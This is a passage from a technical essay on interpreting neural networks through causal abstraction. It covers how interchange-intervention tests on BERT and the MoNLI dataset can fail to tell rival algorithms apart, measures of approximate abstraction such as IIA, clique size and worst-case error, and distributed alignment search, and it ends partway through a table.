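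Mixing sentences with and without "not" still doesn't rule out the rival that carries only "not". There are four kinds of example: forward and reverse relations, each with and without "not". A clique with at least three kinds would rule out all three rivals in the table, since it would contain pairs that differ in relation only, in "not" only, and in both. If a clique has only two kinds, one of the rivals always remains. The paper reports "many" impactful pairs, which shows that both relations are well represented, but two kinds are enough for that.

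### A location that carries only the hypothesis word

The location at row 3 is BERT's vector for the differing word in the hypothesis. This vector starts out representing the word itself, and may still mainly do so at row 3, which is early in the network. In a later row, BERT could then compare this word with the premise's word.

After a swap, such a network would compare the base's premise word with the source's hypothesis word, while INFER uses the relation between the source's own two words. The table compares the two methods, assuming that the network labels identical words "entailment" and unrelated words "neutral". Each pair lists the premise word first.

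| Base words | "Not" in base | Source words | INFER's label | Words the rival compares | Rival's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pug, dog | No | dog, poodle | Neutral | pug, poodle | Neutral |
| dog, poodle | No | pug, dog | Entailment | dog, dog | Entailment |
| tree, elm | Yes | pug, dog | Neutral | tree, dog | Neutral |
| pug, dog | No | dog, pug | Neutral | pug, pug | Entailment |
| pug, dog | Yes | dog, poodle | Entailment | pug, poodle | Neutral |
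| pug, dog | No | elm, tree | Entailment | pug, tree | Neutral |

The rival algorithm matches INFER in the first three rows and differs from it in the last three. The pug and tree sentences are in rows where the two match, so that swap can't distinguish *lexrel* from the hypothesis word either.

The first two rows show how this rival could produce a clique. The clique could consist of examples without "not" that share a general word, such as "dog". Some examples would have breeds in the premise, as in "pug, dog", and the rest would have other breeds in the hypothesis, as in "dog, poodle". Every swap among these examples gives the result INFER predicts, and about half of the swaps are impactful if the two groups are the same size.

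However, this rival can't easily produce a clique that covers many subjects. When the words come from unrelated families, such as dogs and trees, the rival always outputs "neutral", so two examples are linked only if INFER predicts "neutral" in both directions. A clique with both relations can therefore include at most two mutually unrelated families.

The clique of 98 covers 13 of what Geiger and colleagues call hyponyms. They probably counted the more general word in each pair, since their list for the negated examples includes "person", "food" and "anything". The hypothesis word alone can't explain the clique if three or more of the 13 are unrelated, but it might if the 13 are nested, like "dog", "mammal" and "animal".

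A simple test uses two MoNLI examples with the premise and hypothesis exchanged. If the network implements INFER, swapping the internal representation from "dog, pug" into "pug, dog" should change the label from "entailment" to "neutral". A network that stored only the hypothesis word there would instead compare "pug" with "pug" and keep the label "entailment".

### Why a restricted set of inputs can point to the wrong cause

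All these rival algorithms pass the same tests because some properties vary together within a chosen set of examples. A very small causal model shows why this is a problem for the definition of abstraction as well as for the search.

The model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. A middle variable m copies x₁, and the output copies m, so x₂ has no effect. If we consider only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), x₁ and x₂ are always equal.

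In a different algorithm, m copies x₂ and the output copies m. On the two permitted inputs, this algorithm gives the right value of m and the right output. If we set m to 0 or 1 by hand, the model's output changes as the algorithm predicts. The algorithm therefore passes every test of its intermediate variable, even though it computes the output from x₂, which has no effect on the model's output. We can see the mistake only if we allow an input such as (1, 0), where the algorithm predicts 0 and the model returns 1.

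Restricting the explanation to inputs where x₁ equals x₂ makes all of its predictions correct, but the explanation still gives the wrong account of how the model works, even on those inputs. Any such explanation also needs some assumption about untested inputs, because we can always build a second model that matches the first on every tested input and behaves differently on another. But the mistake in this example is easier to avoid, because changing x₂ without changing x₁ would reveal it.

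The same thing happens in MoNLI, with the relation and "not" in place of x₁ and x₂. Among the examples labeled "entailment", "not" is present exactly when the relation is "reverse", so we can't use swaps among those examples to determine whether a location carries the relation or the presence of "not".

Claims of partial implementation are especially vulnerable to this problem. We chose the restricted inputs by hand for the small model, but the 2020 study used a search to choose them, and nothing in that search excluded sets in which another property always varied with *lexrel*.

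### Word identity and MoNLI in 2023

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* later compared INFER with a rival based on word identity. It used DAS to search the vector of the opening marker at three layers of a BERT network that labeled MoNLI perfectly. One candidate algorithm stored the relation between the two words, and another stored only the identity of the premise's word and left the comparison for later.

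At layer 9, the relation reached an IIA of 1.00 and the premise's word reached 0.96. At layer 7, when each variable could occupy 128 directions, the two scored almost the same, with 0.88 for the relation and 0.89 for the word. A researcher who had tested only the relation at layer 7 could have reported 0.88 as good evidence that BERT computes the relation there.

The researchers then learned a second rotation to test whether some of the directions that DAS had found for the relation at layer 9 carried the identity of a single word. Some did, with an IIA of 0.97 or 0.98. They concluded that what had looked like a representation of lexical entailment was a "data structure" holding the identities of both words.

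If a location holds both words, swapping the whole location brings in both of the source's words, and the network then works out the relation between them. Whichever examples researchers choose, every swap gives the same result as it would if the location held *lexrel*. Whole-vector swaps like those of 2020 therefore can't distinguish the two kinds of storage, and researchers have to swap smaller parts.

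It is debatable whether storing the two words counts as a rival to INFER. The exact criterion allows "pug, dog" and "elm, tree" both to stand for "forward", so INFER would still be a correct abstraction of a network that stored them. But "BERT represents lexical entailment here" suggests that BERT has already compared the words by that point, which would be false of such a network.

In another task from the same paper, a rival algorithm that stores identity fails clearly. A small network receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. An algorithm that stores whether each pair matches reached an IIA of 1.00, while one that stores only the identity of the first object never scored above 0.55, where 0.50 is chance. The directions that encode whether a pair matches also couldn't be split to reveal an object's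 identity. The network had therefore computed the relation itself, and the comparison with a rival made this conclusion much stronger.

### Four algorithms for checking a price

Also in 2023, Wu and colleagues studied how Alpaca checks whether a price lies between two limits, in an early attempt to compare several algorithms on a large language model. They wrote four algorithms that always give the right answer but store different intermediate values. The table shows the highest IIA for each algorithm at any location they searched, with the approximate score for a random rotation.

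| Stored value | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The two limits as a single range | 0.72 | 0.60 |

This example shows how a swap separates them. The base question is whether $5.00 is between $3.00 and $8.00, and the answer is yes. The source question is whether $2.00 is between $4.00 and $9.00, and the answer is no.

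If the location stores whether the price is above the lower limit, the swap brings in "not above", and the answer changes to no. If it stores the midpoint, the swap brings in $6.50. The base's price is $1.50 from that midpoint, which is within half the width of the base's range, so the answer stays yes. If it stores the range, the swap brings in $4.00 to $9.00, which contains the base's price of $5.00, so the answer stays yes.

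Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca checks the limits separately and that the other two algorithms don't accurately describe what it does. The first two algorithms are compatible, since the second contains the first one's variable. The meaningful comparison is between these two and the other two, and the difference in scores is large.

But the researchers searched only from the first digit of the price onward, apart from one earlier token used as a control. The instruction gives both limits before the price, so Alpaca could have computed a midpoint or a range and stored it at earlier tokens that they did not search. The low scores are good evidence that Alpaca doesn't carry these values at the price, but weaker evidence that it never computes them.

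The paper says that even an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure that is "perhaps not the only correct abstraction". It also points out that researchers can test only the algorithms they think of.

### Counting the algorithms that fit one network

For a very small network, we can list every candidate algorithm, including those we would not have thought of. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* did this for networks trained on simple logical functions. Its main example is "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true.

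There is more than one natural way to compute XOR. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is true and whether the inputs are not both true, then requires both conditions. Another checks whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is true, then accepts either. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each and tried every way of aligning these two algorithms with its units. Both algorithms achieved perfect IIA, with 159 perfect alignments in total.

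The researchers also wrote out all 56 formulas for "exclusive or" up to a certain length and tested them on one network. Four of the formulas had perfect alignments, 12 in total. Across many networks of this size, an average of 2.7 algorithms fitted each network, with about 10 alignments. The median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 in networks with two units in each hidden layer to 3,700 in networks with five, excluding networks for which the search found none. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect alignment.

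Some of this variety is less serious than the counts suggest. Two of the four formulas that fitted the same network are:

- not (A and B), and (A or B)
- not [(A and B) or not (A or B)]

These formulas do the same calculation with true and false swapped in the intermediate values. One uses a unit to store whether A and B are not both true, and the other uses the same unit to store whether they are both true. Most people would call this one algorithm written in two ways, unlike the two algorithms in the main example, which store different facts about the inputs.

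The tests were also much weaker than they could have been. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so each intermediate variable can be tested on only 16 combinations of base and source, and in four of those the swap changes nothing. The study's definition of IIA covers only one variable at a time.

An algorithm for a richer task has to pass more tests. When the researchers trained a network to compute several logical functions at once, fewer explanations fitted as they added functions, up to about four. They expected this, because a network that has more to do has fewer spare units. But they argue that anyone who thinks large networks don't have the problem of multiple fitting explanations has to show why.

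Researchers have discussed two ways to respond when several explanations pass the same tests. We can accept them all, as long as each predicts the network's behavior and helps us control it. Or we can make the criteria stricter, for example by requiring a causal justification for leaving parts of the network out. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't single out one candidate in their experiments.

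The first response is reasonable if the explanations agree about everything we want to predict. It doesn't help with INFER and its rivals, because they predict different results for some swaps, and we can run those swaps.

### Choosing swaps on which the candidates disagree

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn this idea into a procedure:

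1. List the candidate algorithms that fit the network's ordinary behavior.
2. Find the cheapest intervention for which at least two candidates predict different results.
3. Carry it out on the network and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until the remaining candidates agree about every permitted intervention up to a set cost.

If the correct algorithm was on the original list, every remaining candidate is guaranteed to match the network on all those interventions, including ones nobody has run. Several candidates may remain, but we can use any of them for those interventions.

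Two swaps would be enough to single out *lexrel* from the four possibilities in the first table of this section. We first swap between two MoNLI examples that differ only in relation. If the output reverses, the location carries either *lexrel* or the final answer. We then swap between two examples that differ only in "not". If the output stays the same, only *lexrel* remains.

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the procedure on networks that take images of three handwritten digits. The first digit is a pointer. If it is below 5, it selects the left digit, and otherwise the right one. The correct output is 1 if the selected digit is 5 or more. In the images used to describe each network's ordinary behavior, large digits were close to red and small ones close to green. A network can therefore do as well using color as using shape, and networks trained only on such images relied on color and were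 right 100% of the time.

The researchers examined 18 networks on 10 images each. They built the networks so that one internal unit summarized each digit, so they already knew the alignment. They made no assumption about whether that unit responded to shape, color or a mixture. The permitted interventions recolored a digit or replaced it with a digit of the other size, and the penalty for recoloring was the size of the change in color.

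For the 15 networks that the candidates were designed to describe, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to cover all changes up to half the color scale. Their total cost was 4.0, compared with 33.9 for interventions chosen at random, without checking whether the candidates disagreed. The guarantee held in all 1,728 runs where the correct algorithm was on the list.

### When none of the candidates is true

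The guarantee holds only if the correct algorithm is on the list, and the procedure can't check this by itself. The other three networks were built to show what happens when it isn't. They selected between the left and right digits through a separate path that bypassed the pointer's summary unit. Setting that unit by hand didn't change the output, although under every candidate algorithm, it should have.

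The candidates' agreement about this unit gave the procedure no basis for testing it. When the researchers permitted interventions on the unit and on larger changes to the image, 97% of runs ended with a false guarantee. Adding 20 random interventions afterward exposed 69% of these false guarantees. Random testing from the start, regardless of where the candidates agreed, showed in 97% of runs that no candidate could be right.

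MoNLI provides an even simpler case. Suppose that INFER and the final answer are our only candidates. They disagree when exactly one of the two examples contains "not", so we might choose two examples that differ only in "not". INFER predicts that the output will stay the same, while the other candidate predicts that it will reverse. If the location does nothing, the output also stays the same, so we discard the final answer and the procedure stops with INFER as the only candidate left.

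A few random swaps would correct this, because INFER is wrong on half of all swaps at an inert location. Khanzadeh and colleagues give the number of random tests needed as ln(1/β) ÷ ρ, where ρ is the share of interventions on which the surviving candidates are wrong and β is the accepted risk of missing the error. With β = 0.05, six swaps are enough if ρ = 0.5, but 300 are needed if ρ = 0.01.

The procedure would need changes to work on BERT. It discards a candidate after one wrong prediction, so it would reject INFER at row 3 almost immediately, along with every other candidate that fits only some of the inputs. Researchers could instead compare the candidates' accuracy on swaps where their predictions differ, or allow different algorithms for different inputs. They would also need to find the alignment first, and a flexible enough search can produce spurious alignments for the wrong candidates.

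## How was approximate implementation later defined?

If a single wrong prediction is enough to reject an algorithm, hardly any algorithm will pass a test on a network like BERT. The alternative is to measure how far the network's responses are from the algorithm's and accept some error. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern had already given a definition of this kind in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) when Geiger and colleagues began their experiments. They extended the exact theory to simple models that are slightly wrong, which in their view includes high-level scientific models in general.

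### Two routes to the same answer

The main example is El Niño, a recurring warming of the Pacific. A detailed model contains wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at many points near the equator, and the winds affect the temperatures. A simple model has one variable for the overall wind pattern and one for the overall temperature pattern. El Niño is one value of the temperature variable.

Suppose we set the winds in the detailed model to a particular map. There are two ways to work out which overall temperature pattern should follow:

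1. Run the detailed model to get a map of temperatures, then translate this map into a value of the simple variable.
2. Translate the wind map into a value of the simple wind variable, then run the simple model.

In an exact abstraction, both routes always give the same answer. In an approximate one, the distance between the two answers is the error. Write L for the detailed model, H for the simple one, u for the background conditions (the "context"), and I for the intervention. If τ translates states and ω translates interventions, the error is

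distance( τ(L(u, I)), H(u′, ω(I)) ),

where u′ is the simple model's counterpart of u. Beckers and colleagues take the largest error over all contexts and all permitted interventions, using whichever way of matching contexts makes this number smallest. If the result is at most α, then H is a τ-α approximate abstraction of L. An α of 0 gives exact abstraction.

For a neural network, the context is the base input, and the intervention replaces an internal state. If a network that adds numbers gives sums that are never off by more than 0.5 after such a replacement, α is 0.5.

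The value of α depends on which interventions we permit. The network with backup copies, described earlier, has an α of 0 if we swap x + y and z only one at a time. If we also swap them together, α is 27, because we can set x + y to 18 and z to 9 on the base input (0, 0, 0) and the network still returns 0 instead of 27. Beckers and colleagues included interventions on several variables because variables sometimes act together.

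This worst-case measure is of little use for networks that output labels. A label is either right or wrong, so the natural distance, and therefore α, can only be 0 or 1. A network that fails one swap in seven million gets the same score as one that fails most of them.

### Averaging over contexts and interventions

Beckers and colleagues also defined milder measures for models in which each context has a probability. One measure averages each intervention's error over contexts and takes the largest average. Another gives the probability that the error is at least β, which suits researchers who can tolerate small errors but not large ones.

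There are many low-level ways to carry out a single high-level intervention, and some are unrealistic. For example, you could bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but nobody heats a room that way. A further measure therefore assigns each low-level version of an intervention a probability and averages over the versions.

In MoNLI, we can set *lexrel* to "forward" with the state from any of the 1,339 "forward" examples. Suppose these states always work, while the states from "reverse" examples have no effect. Swaps from "forward" sources are then correct 100% of the time, and swaps from "reverse" sources 50% of the time, because doing nothing is correct when the base is already "reverse". The IIA is 75%, which looks like a fair match, but the measure that averages over versions takes the worse of the two high-level interventions and gives an error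 of 50%, the same as for a location with no effect. A clique search would find no set with both relations, because no swap between a "forward" and a "reverse" example works in both directions.

Either early study could have used these measures, but the 2020 paper doesn't cite them. Geiger and colleagues cited them in 2021 among the theories they drew on, but they tested for exact abstraction and counted cliques to show how widely it held. They therefore didn't calculate an α for the "approximate causal structure" mentioned in their abstract.

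### Simplifying in several steps

Researchers often simplify a model in stages and want to know the total error without comparing the final model with the original. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) showed that an estimate made this way can be badly wrong. In its example, two air conditioners affect a room's temperature. The first simplification ignores one of them, and the second ignores both.

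They compared the models' predictions with both air conditioners on setting 100, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how one probability distribution differs from another. The first step had an error of 0.22 and the second 0.39, but the error between the original model and the final one was 1.52. The original model gave a 39% chance of a temperature above the lowest value on the scale, while the final model gave a 0.01% chance.

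Rischel and Weichwald replaced this measure with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which reflects how much one can learn from a single observation about which of two models produced it. They define the error as the largest distance over all sets of variables one could intervene on and all values one could set them to. The total error then can't exceed the sum of the errors at each step. For the air conditioners, the steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the total is 0.37.

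*Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2024) also defines abstraction error as a worst case, but leaves the choice of distance open. It proves that the framework Rischel and Weichwald used is equivalent to constructive abstraction under certain conditions, so results from one can carry over to the other.

Failure rates on swaps can also be added to get an upper bound. If a network and a pruned version of it disagree on 5% of swaps, and the pruned version and an algorithm disagree on 5% of the corresponding swaps, then the network and the algorithm disagree on at most 10%. This limit isn't guaranteed if the two percentages come from different sets of swaps.

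There is a further difficulty when the first step changes the network's internal numbers and the second turns those numbers into labels. Beckers and colleagues point out that distances at the two levels may be unrelated, so a small numerical change can have a large effect after translation. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), which presents a method for pruning networks by replacing some of their mechanisms, gives a bound for this case. A classifier computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next. If simplification moves no score by more than ε, and the margin is greater than 2ε, the label can't change. Therefore

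share of swaps with different labels ≤ share with a margin of at most 2ε + share with a score that moves by more than ε.

For example, suppose the network scores "entailment" at 3.0 and "neutral" at 1.2 after a swap. If each of the simpler model's scores is within 0.8 of the network's, it scores "entailment" at least 2.2 and "neutral" at most 2.0, so "entailment" still ranks higher. If 4% of swaps have too small a margin and 3% have a score that differs too much, the two models agree on at least 93% of swaps. The bound applies only when the simpler model also computes scores, so it works for a pruned network but not for INFER.

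### The definition of 2025

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues brought these measures under one general definition. It takes a translation of states and interventions as given, and asks the researcher to choose four things:

- Sim, a function that compares the translated state of the network with the state of the algorithm and returns a number
- P, a probability distribution over interventions
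- S, a statistic that summarizes the numbers, such as their average
- η, a cut-off

The score is the statistic S of Sim( τ(L(I)), H(ω(I)) ) over interventions I drawn from P. If the score is above η, the algorithm is an "η-approximate abstraction" of the network. If Sim is a distance and S is the maximum, the score is the worst-case error of Beckers and colleagues. A lower score is then better, so η must be an upper limit, although the definition requires a score above η.

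The paper illustrates the definition with a detailed model that adds any two whole numbers and a simple model that adds only multiples of ten. We translate a number from the detailed model to the simple one by rounding it down to a multiple of ten. For 12 + 25, the detailed model gives 37, which translates to 30. The simple model adds 10 and 20 and also gets 30. For 17 + 25, the detailed model gives 42, which translates to 40, but the simple model still adds 10 and 20 and gets 30.

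The error is 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. Of the 100 combinations of last digits, 45 add up to 10 or more. If all combinations are equally likely, the average error is 0.45 × 10, or 4.5, as in the paper. Other measures describe the same pair of models quite differently:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Largest error | 10 |
| Average error | 4.5 |
| Share of additions with exactly the same answer | 55% |
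| Share of additions with an error of at most 10 | 100% |
| Largest share of inputs that can exchange their first numbers without any error | 30% |

The last row corresponds to a clique. If the first number always ends in 0 to 4 and the second in 0 to 5, the last digits never add up to more than 9, however we recombine the numbers. This covers 30 (5 × 6) of the 100 combinations of last digits, and no larger set works.

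### IIA as a special case

Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case of the general definition. Sim is 1 if the network and the algorithm give the same output and 0 if they don't, P is a distribution over swaps, and S is the expected value. Because Sim is always 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability that a swap drawn from P succeeds. If P gives every swap the same probability, the score is the fraction of swaps that succeed, as defined at the start, which researchers usually estimate from a sample.

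Under this definition, IIA is one of many possible measures of approximate implementation. Sim could instead compare the probabilities the two models assign to each answer, so that a narrow miss counts less than a confident mistake.

The definition also covers methods that don't examine a network's internal structure. LIME, introduced in 2016, explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on similar inputs. Geiger and colleagues show that LIME's measure of accuracy fits their definition if P includes only those similar inputs and no changes to internal states. But LIME gives the same explanation for any two networks with the same behavior, even if they compute their answers differently. A high score is therefore evidence of implementation only if P includes interventions on the network's internal states.

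The cliques of 2020 and 2021 also fit the definition. If P covers only swaps within a clique, the IIA is 100%, so the algorithm passes any cut-off below that. Using a clique requires perfect agreement on fewer inputs, while averaging over the full dataset includes all the inputs and allows some failures. But P depends on the results of the swaps when a clique is used.

### How clique size and IIA differ

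Neither a high IIA nor a large clique guarantees the other. The table shows four imaginary results for 1,000 examples, ignoring swaps of an example with itself. The third column uses the rule from Beckers and colleagues that averages over contexts but takes the worst case over interventions.

| Pattern of failures | IIA | Success rate of the worst source | Largest clique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples fail whenever they are the source | 90% | 0% | 900 |
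| Each swap has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others | 90% | About 87% | About 40 |
| The examples form ten groups of 100, and swaps fail only within a group | 90% | 90% | 10 |
| Swaps succeed only among 300 of the examples | 9% | 0% | 300 |

The first three networks have the same IIA, but their largest cliques range from 10 to 900. Ranking the networks by largest clique alone would put the fourth far above the second, although the fourth fails 91% of its swaps. The worst-case error is 1 for all four.

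The third row is the most extreme case possible. Turán's theorem (1941) gives the largest number of lines a graph can have without containing a clique of a given size. A graph of 1,000 points with no clique of 10 has at most 444,444 lines, or 89.0% of the 499,500 possible, so a graph with lines between 90% of its pairs must contain a clique of 10. It need not contain a clique of 11, because the ten groups in the table have 450,000 lines, or 90.1%, and no clique larger than 10.

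The IIA gives an even weaker guarantee because it counts the two directions of a swap separately. If every failure affects a different pair, a 10% failure rate removes about 20% of the lines. An IIA of 90% then guarantees a clique of only 5.

In the other direction, a clique of 300 guarantees that 300² of the 1,000² swaps succeed, or 9%. The clique of 383 for the object noun phrase guarantees 14.7%. By Turán's theorem, the largest clique could be that size even if 99.9% of swaps succeeded. The 38.3% that Geiger and colleagues reported in 2021 is therefore compatible with almost any IIA above 14.7%.

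Real failures are unlikely to follow the pattern of the third row, where swaps fail only within groups. *Bucketing the Good Apples* reports the opposite pattern. In one experiment, the researchers looked for a part of a Llama model's state that represents the language spoken in a city. The alignment they learned had an IIA of only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs could be swapped in both directions. But among English-speaking cities, and among Spanish-speaking ones, about 98% of swaps succeeded.

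These dense groups are weaker evidence than they seem. If both cities are English-speaking, the language shouldn't change, so a location that has no effect would also pass. The low average is therefore more informative here than the size of the groups, and *Bucketing the Good Apples* treats the result as a failure to isolate language in general.

In another experiment from the same paper, a Gemma model had to recall items from a list. A simple rule picked out a set of inputs with an IIA of 90%, and 81% of the pairs in the set could be swapped in both directions. We would expect 81% if the two directions failed independently, since 0.9² is 0.81.

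### The 2020 result in each measure

We can now restate what Geiger and colleagues found at the hypothesis word in row 3 of BERT:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Largest clique found | 98 of 2,678 examples, or 3.7% |
| Swaps within that clique | 9,604 of 7,171,684, or 0.13% |
| Swaps within any of the four cliques | 17,151, or 0.24% |
| Worst-case error within a clique | 0 |
| Worst-case error on all of MoNLI | 1, the maximum |
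| IIA on all of MoNLI | Not reported |

The worst-case error on the full dataset is 1 because at least one swap failed.

The most important omission is the IIA, the share of all swaps that succeeded. The cliques show that this was at least 0.24%. It could have been as high as 99.5% even with no clique larger than 98, because about 35,000 well-placed failures are enough to rule out a larger one. "Partially" could therefore describe a location that nearly always behaves like *lexrel* or one that hardly ever does. All seven million swaps had already been run, so counting the successes would have given the IIA.

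Separate averages for impactful swaps and other swaps would have let readers see how far BERT was from INFER on the whole dataset, and the cliques would have shown whether the successes were concentrated in certain examples.

### What the definitions leave to the researcher

Geiger and colleagues see the openness of their definition as an advantage. They argue that the right measure depends on the purpose, and that safety might require a perfectly accurate explanation for some inputs but not for others. But this openness also means that two researchers can both report an approximate abstraction and mean different things.

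The choice of interventions can affect the score more than anything about the network. If nine out of ten swaps on MoNLI combined examples with the same *lexrel*, an inert location would score 90% instead of 50%. Khanzadeh and colleagues found a large gap of this kind in a simplified version of their handwritten-digit experiment. Ordinary accuracy again couldn't distinguish shape from color, but the intended algorithm, which uses shape, gave the wrong prediction for 52% of interventions that changed at most two variables.

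There can be good reasons to leave some interventions out. Beckers and colleagues note that the ideal gas law applies only to gases in equilibrium, so it would be unfair to judge it on other states. But someone who uses the law knows this restriction before making a prediction, while the 2020 cliques came with no rule for determining in advance where they applied.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as similar. Even for IIA, *PLOT* describes agreement between outputs as "task-dependent". In the example with multiples of ten, agreement rises from 55% to 100% if we accept errors of up to 10. That tolerance might be reasonable for sums in the millions, but not for sums below 20.

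Rischel and Weichwald object to choosing a distance at all. They argue that we can only choose one if we know what the simple model is for, and if we know that, we can test directly how well it does the job. If we don't, we need a general measure of resemblance, such as theirs. Their argument is good when people want to use the simple model in place of a more detailed one. It is less convincing for INFER, because nobody needs INFER to label sentences in BERT's place. The aim is to find out how BERT works, and comparing the labels after each swap is reasonable for that purpose.

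The general definition doesn't set a value for η either. If η is 0.4, INFER is an η-approximate abstraction of any network that labels MoNLI correctly, even if *lexrel* is aligned to an inert location. A meaningful cut-off has to be well above the chance level for the same swaps. That chance level was 95.4% in one of Asiaee's tests.

Each score applies to only one alignment, so the best score also depends on how many alignments the researchers tried and which kinds they allowed.

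## Was the shortfall in the network or in the search?

The 2020 and 2021 studies only allowed a variable to correspond to the whole vector at some token in some layer, so every swap replaced all 768 numbers in that vector. If BERT stored *lexrel* in part of the vector and something else in the rest, the swap replaced both. Geiger and colleagues gave this as one reason larger matching sets might exist, and suggested experimenting on individual units instead, though individual units can also be the wrong parts to swap.

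### A variable that no single unit holds

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* explains the problem with a network that computes logical "and". Its inputs, p and q, are each 0 (false) or 1 (true). The algorithm stores each input in its own variable and answers "true" if both are true. The network has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

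h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network's output is always correct.

The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°. With h₁ and h₂ as axes, the hidden state is the point (p, q) rotated by 20° around the origin. Changing p from 0 to 1 moves the state by 0.94 along h₁ and 0.34 along h₂, so p is spread across both units.

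Suppose we align the first input with h₁, and choose (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. The algorithm combines p = 1 from the source with q = 1 from the base, so the answer should be "true". In the network, the swap changes h₁ from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves h₂ at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, and the network's answer is "false". The missing 0.34 is the part of p that is in h₂.

If we rotate both states back by 20° before swapping, their coordinates are exactly p and q. We can then swap only the first coordinate, rotate the result forward again and run the rest of the network. The sum is now 1.88 and the answer is "true".

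The damage depends on the angle. At 45°, the units compute 0.71p − 0.71q and 0.71p + 0.71q, and a network can solve the task using only the second unit, by testing whether it is greater than 1. The table shows how many of the 16 ordered pairs give the right output when different parts of the state stand for the first input.

| Part of the state swapped | Network turned by 20° | Network turned by 45° |
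|---|---|---|
| First unit | 15 | 12 |
| Second unit | 11 | 12 |
| Both units | 12 | 12 |
| First coordinate after turning back | 16 | 16 |

Always answering "false" would also be right on 12 of the 16 pairs, so no choice of units in the 45° network does better than a constant answer. Yet the network matches the algorithm perfectly in the rotated coordinates. Swapping both units, which corresponds to the whole-vector swaps of 2020, fails because it brings in the source's second input along with the first.

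### How distributed alignment search works

In a trained network, nobody knows the angle in advance, and the state may have hundreds of axes. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation as follows:

1. Choose a location and the number of rotated coordinates, k, that will stand for the variable.
2. Start with an orthogonal matrix R, which turns a vector, and possibly mirrors it, without stretching it.
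3. Run the network on a base and a source, and multiply both states by R.
4. Replace the first k coordinates of the base's rotated state with those of the source.
5. Undo the rotation, put the result back into the base's run and let the network finish.
6. Make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and treat its output as the correct answer. Adjust R by gradient descent so that the network's output moves toward that answer.
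7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with many pairs, then fix R and measure IIA.

Only R changes during this search, while the network's weights stay as they were. If b and s are the states from the base and the source, the new state is

b + RᵀPR(s − b),

where Rᵀ undoes the rotation and P keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero. In other words, DAS takes the difference between the two states, keeps the part that lies along the k learned directions, and adds it to the base's state.

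DAS uses gradient descent, so it doesn't have to try every alignment separately. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 units from a layer of 32, and the researchers estimated that testing them all would take about 19 years, compared with 502 seconds for DAS.

Researchers using DAS still have to choose which location to search. Rotating all the tokens in one BERT layer together would require a matrix with about 15 billion entries, so the experiments on BERT searched the vector of a single token. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard DAS also requires a manual search over k. Boundless DAS, which Wu and colleagues applied to Alpaca, learns k along with the rotation. DAS also uses the same rotation for every input, so it can't find a variable that the network stores in different places for different inputs.

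### Are two pairs alike?

The first test of DAS used the task mentioned earlier, in which a network decides whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs contain equal objects or both contain different ones. (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. Each object is a random list of numbers. The researchers trained three-layer networks on 1.92 million examples, and the networks were always right on objects that were not in the training data.

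The table shows the best IIA for three algorithms that solve the task. Guessing would give 0.50. The last column gives the best result in layer 1 without a rotation.

| What the algorithm stores | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 1, unrotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| The first object | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

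The unrotated scores come from two methods, one using blocks of neighboring units and the other using the units closest to the directions DAS had learned. Neither search was exhaustive, so a better set of units may exist. Still, a researcher with only these methods could have reported 0.73 as a partial implementation, when the match in that layer was complete.

For the algorithm with two variables, the researchers sometimes swapped one variable and sometimes both, taking each new value from its own source. The score of 1.00 therefore includes joint swaps, which the 2021 study of quantified sentences left out.

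The low scores in layers 2 and 3 are harder to interpret. The network may already have combined the two comparisons into an answer, or it may store them in a form that no rotation can isolate. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with a similar network and also found that scores fell sharply in the third layer with a rotation. With maps that can bend the space as well as rotate it, the scores were close to perfect in every layer.

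The algorithm that stores the first object still scored about 50% with these non-linear maps. But further experiments suggested the maps were too weak, because the network's state seemed to encode the object. A score of 0.52 is therefore poor evidence that the network has discarded the object's identity. It shows only that DAS found no directions that the network uses the way the algorithm uses the stored object.

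### MoNLI with learned rotations

The paper that introduced DAS also reanalyzed MoNLI with a perfectly accurate BERT network. The table gives the IIA at the opening marker when each variable could use 256 of the vector's 768 directions. The last column gives the score for the units closest to the best learned directions.

| What the algorithm stores | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 | Unrotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
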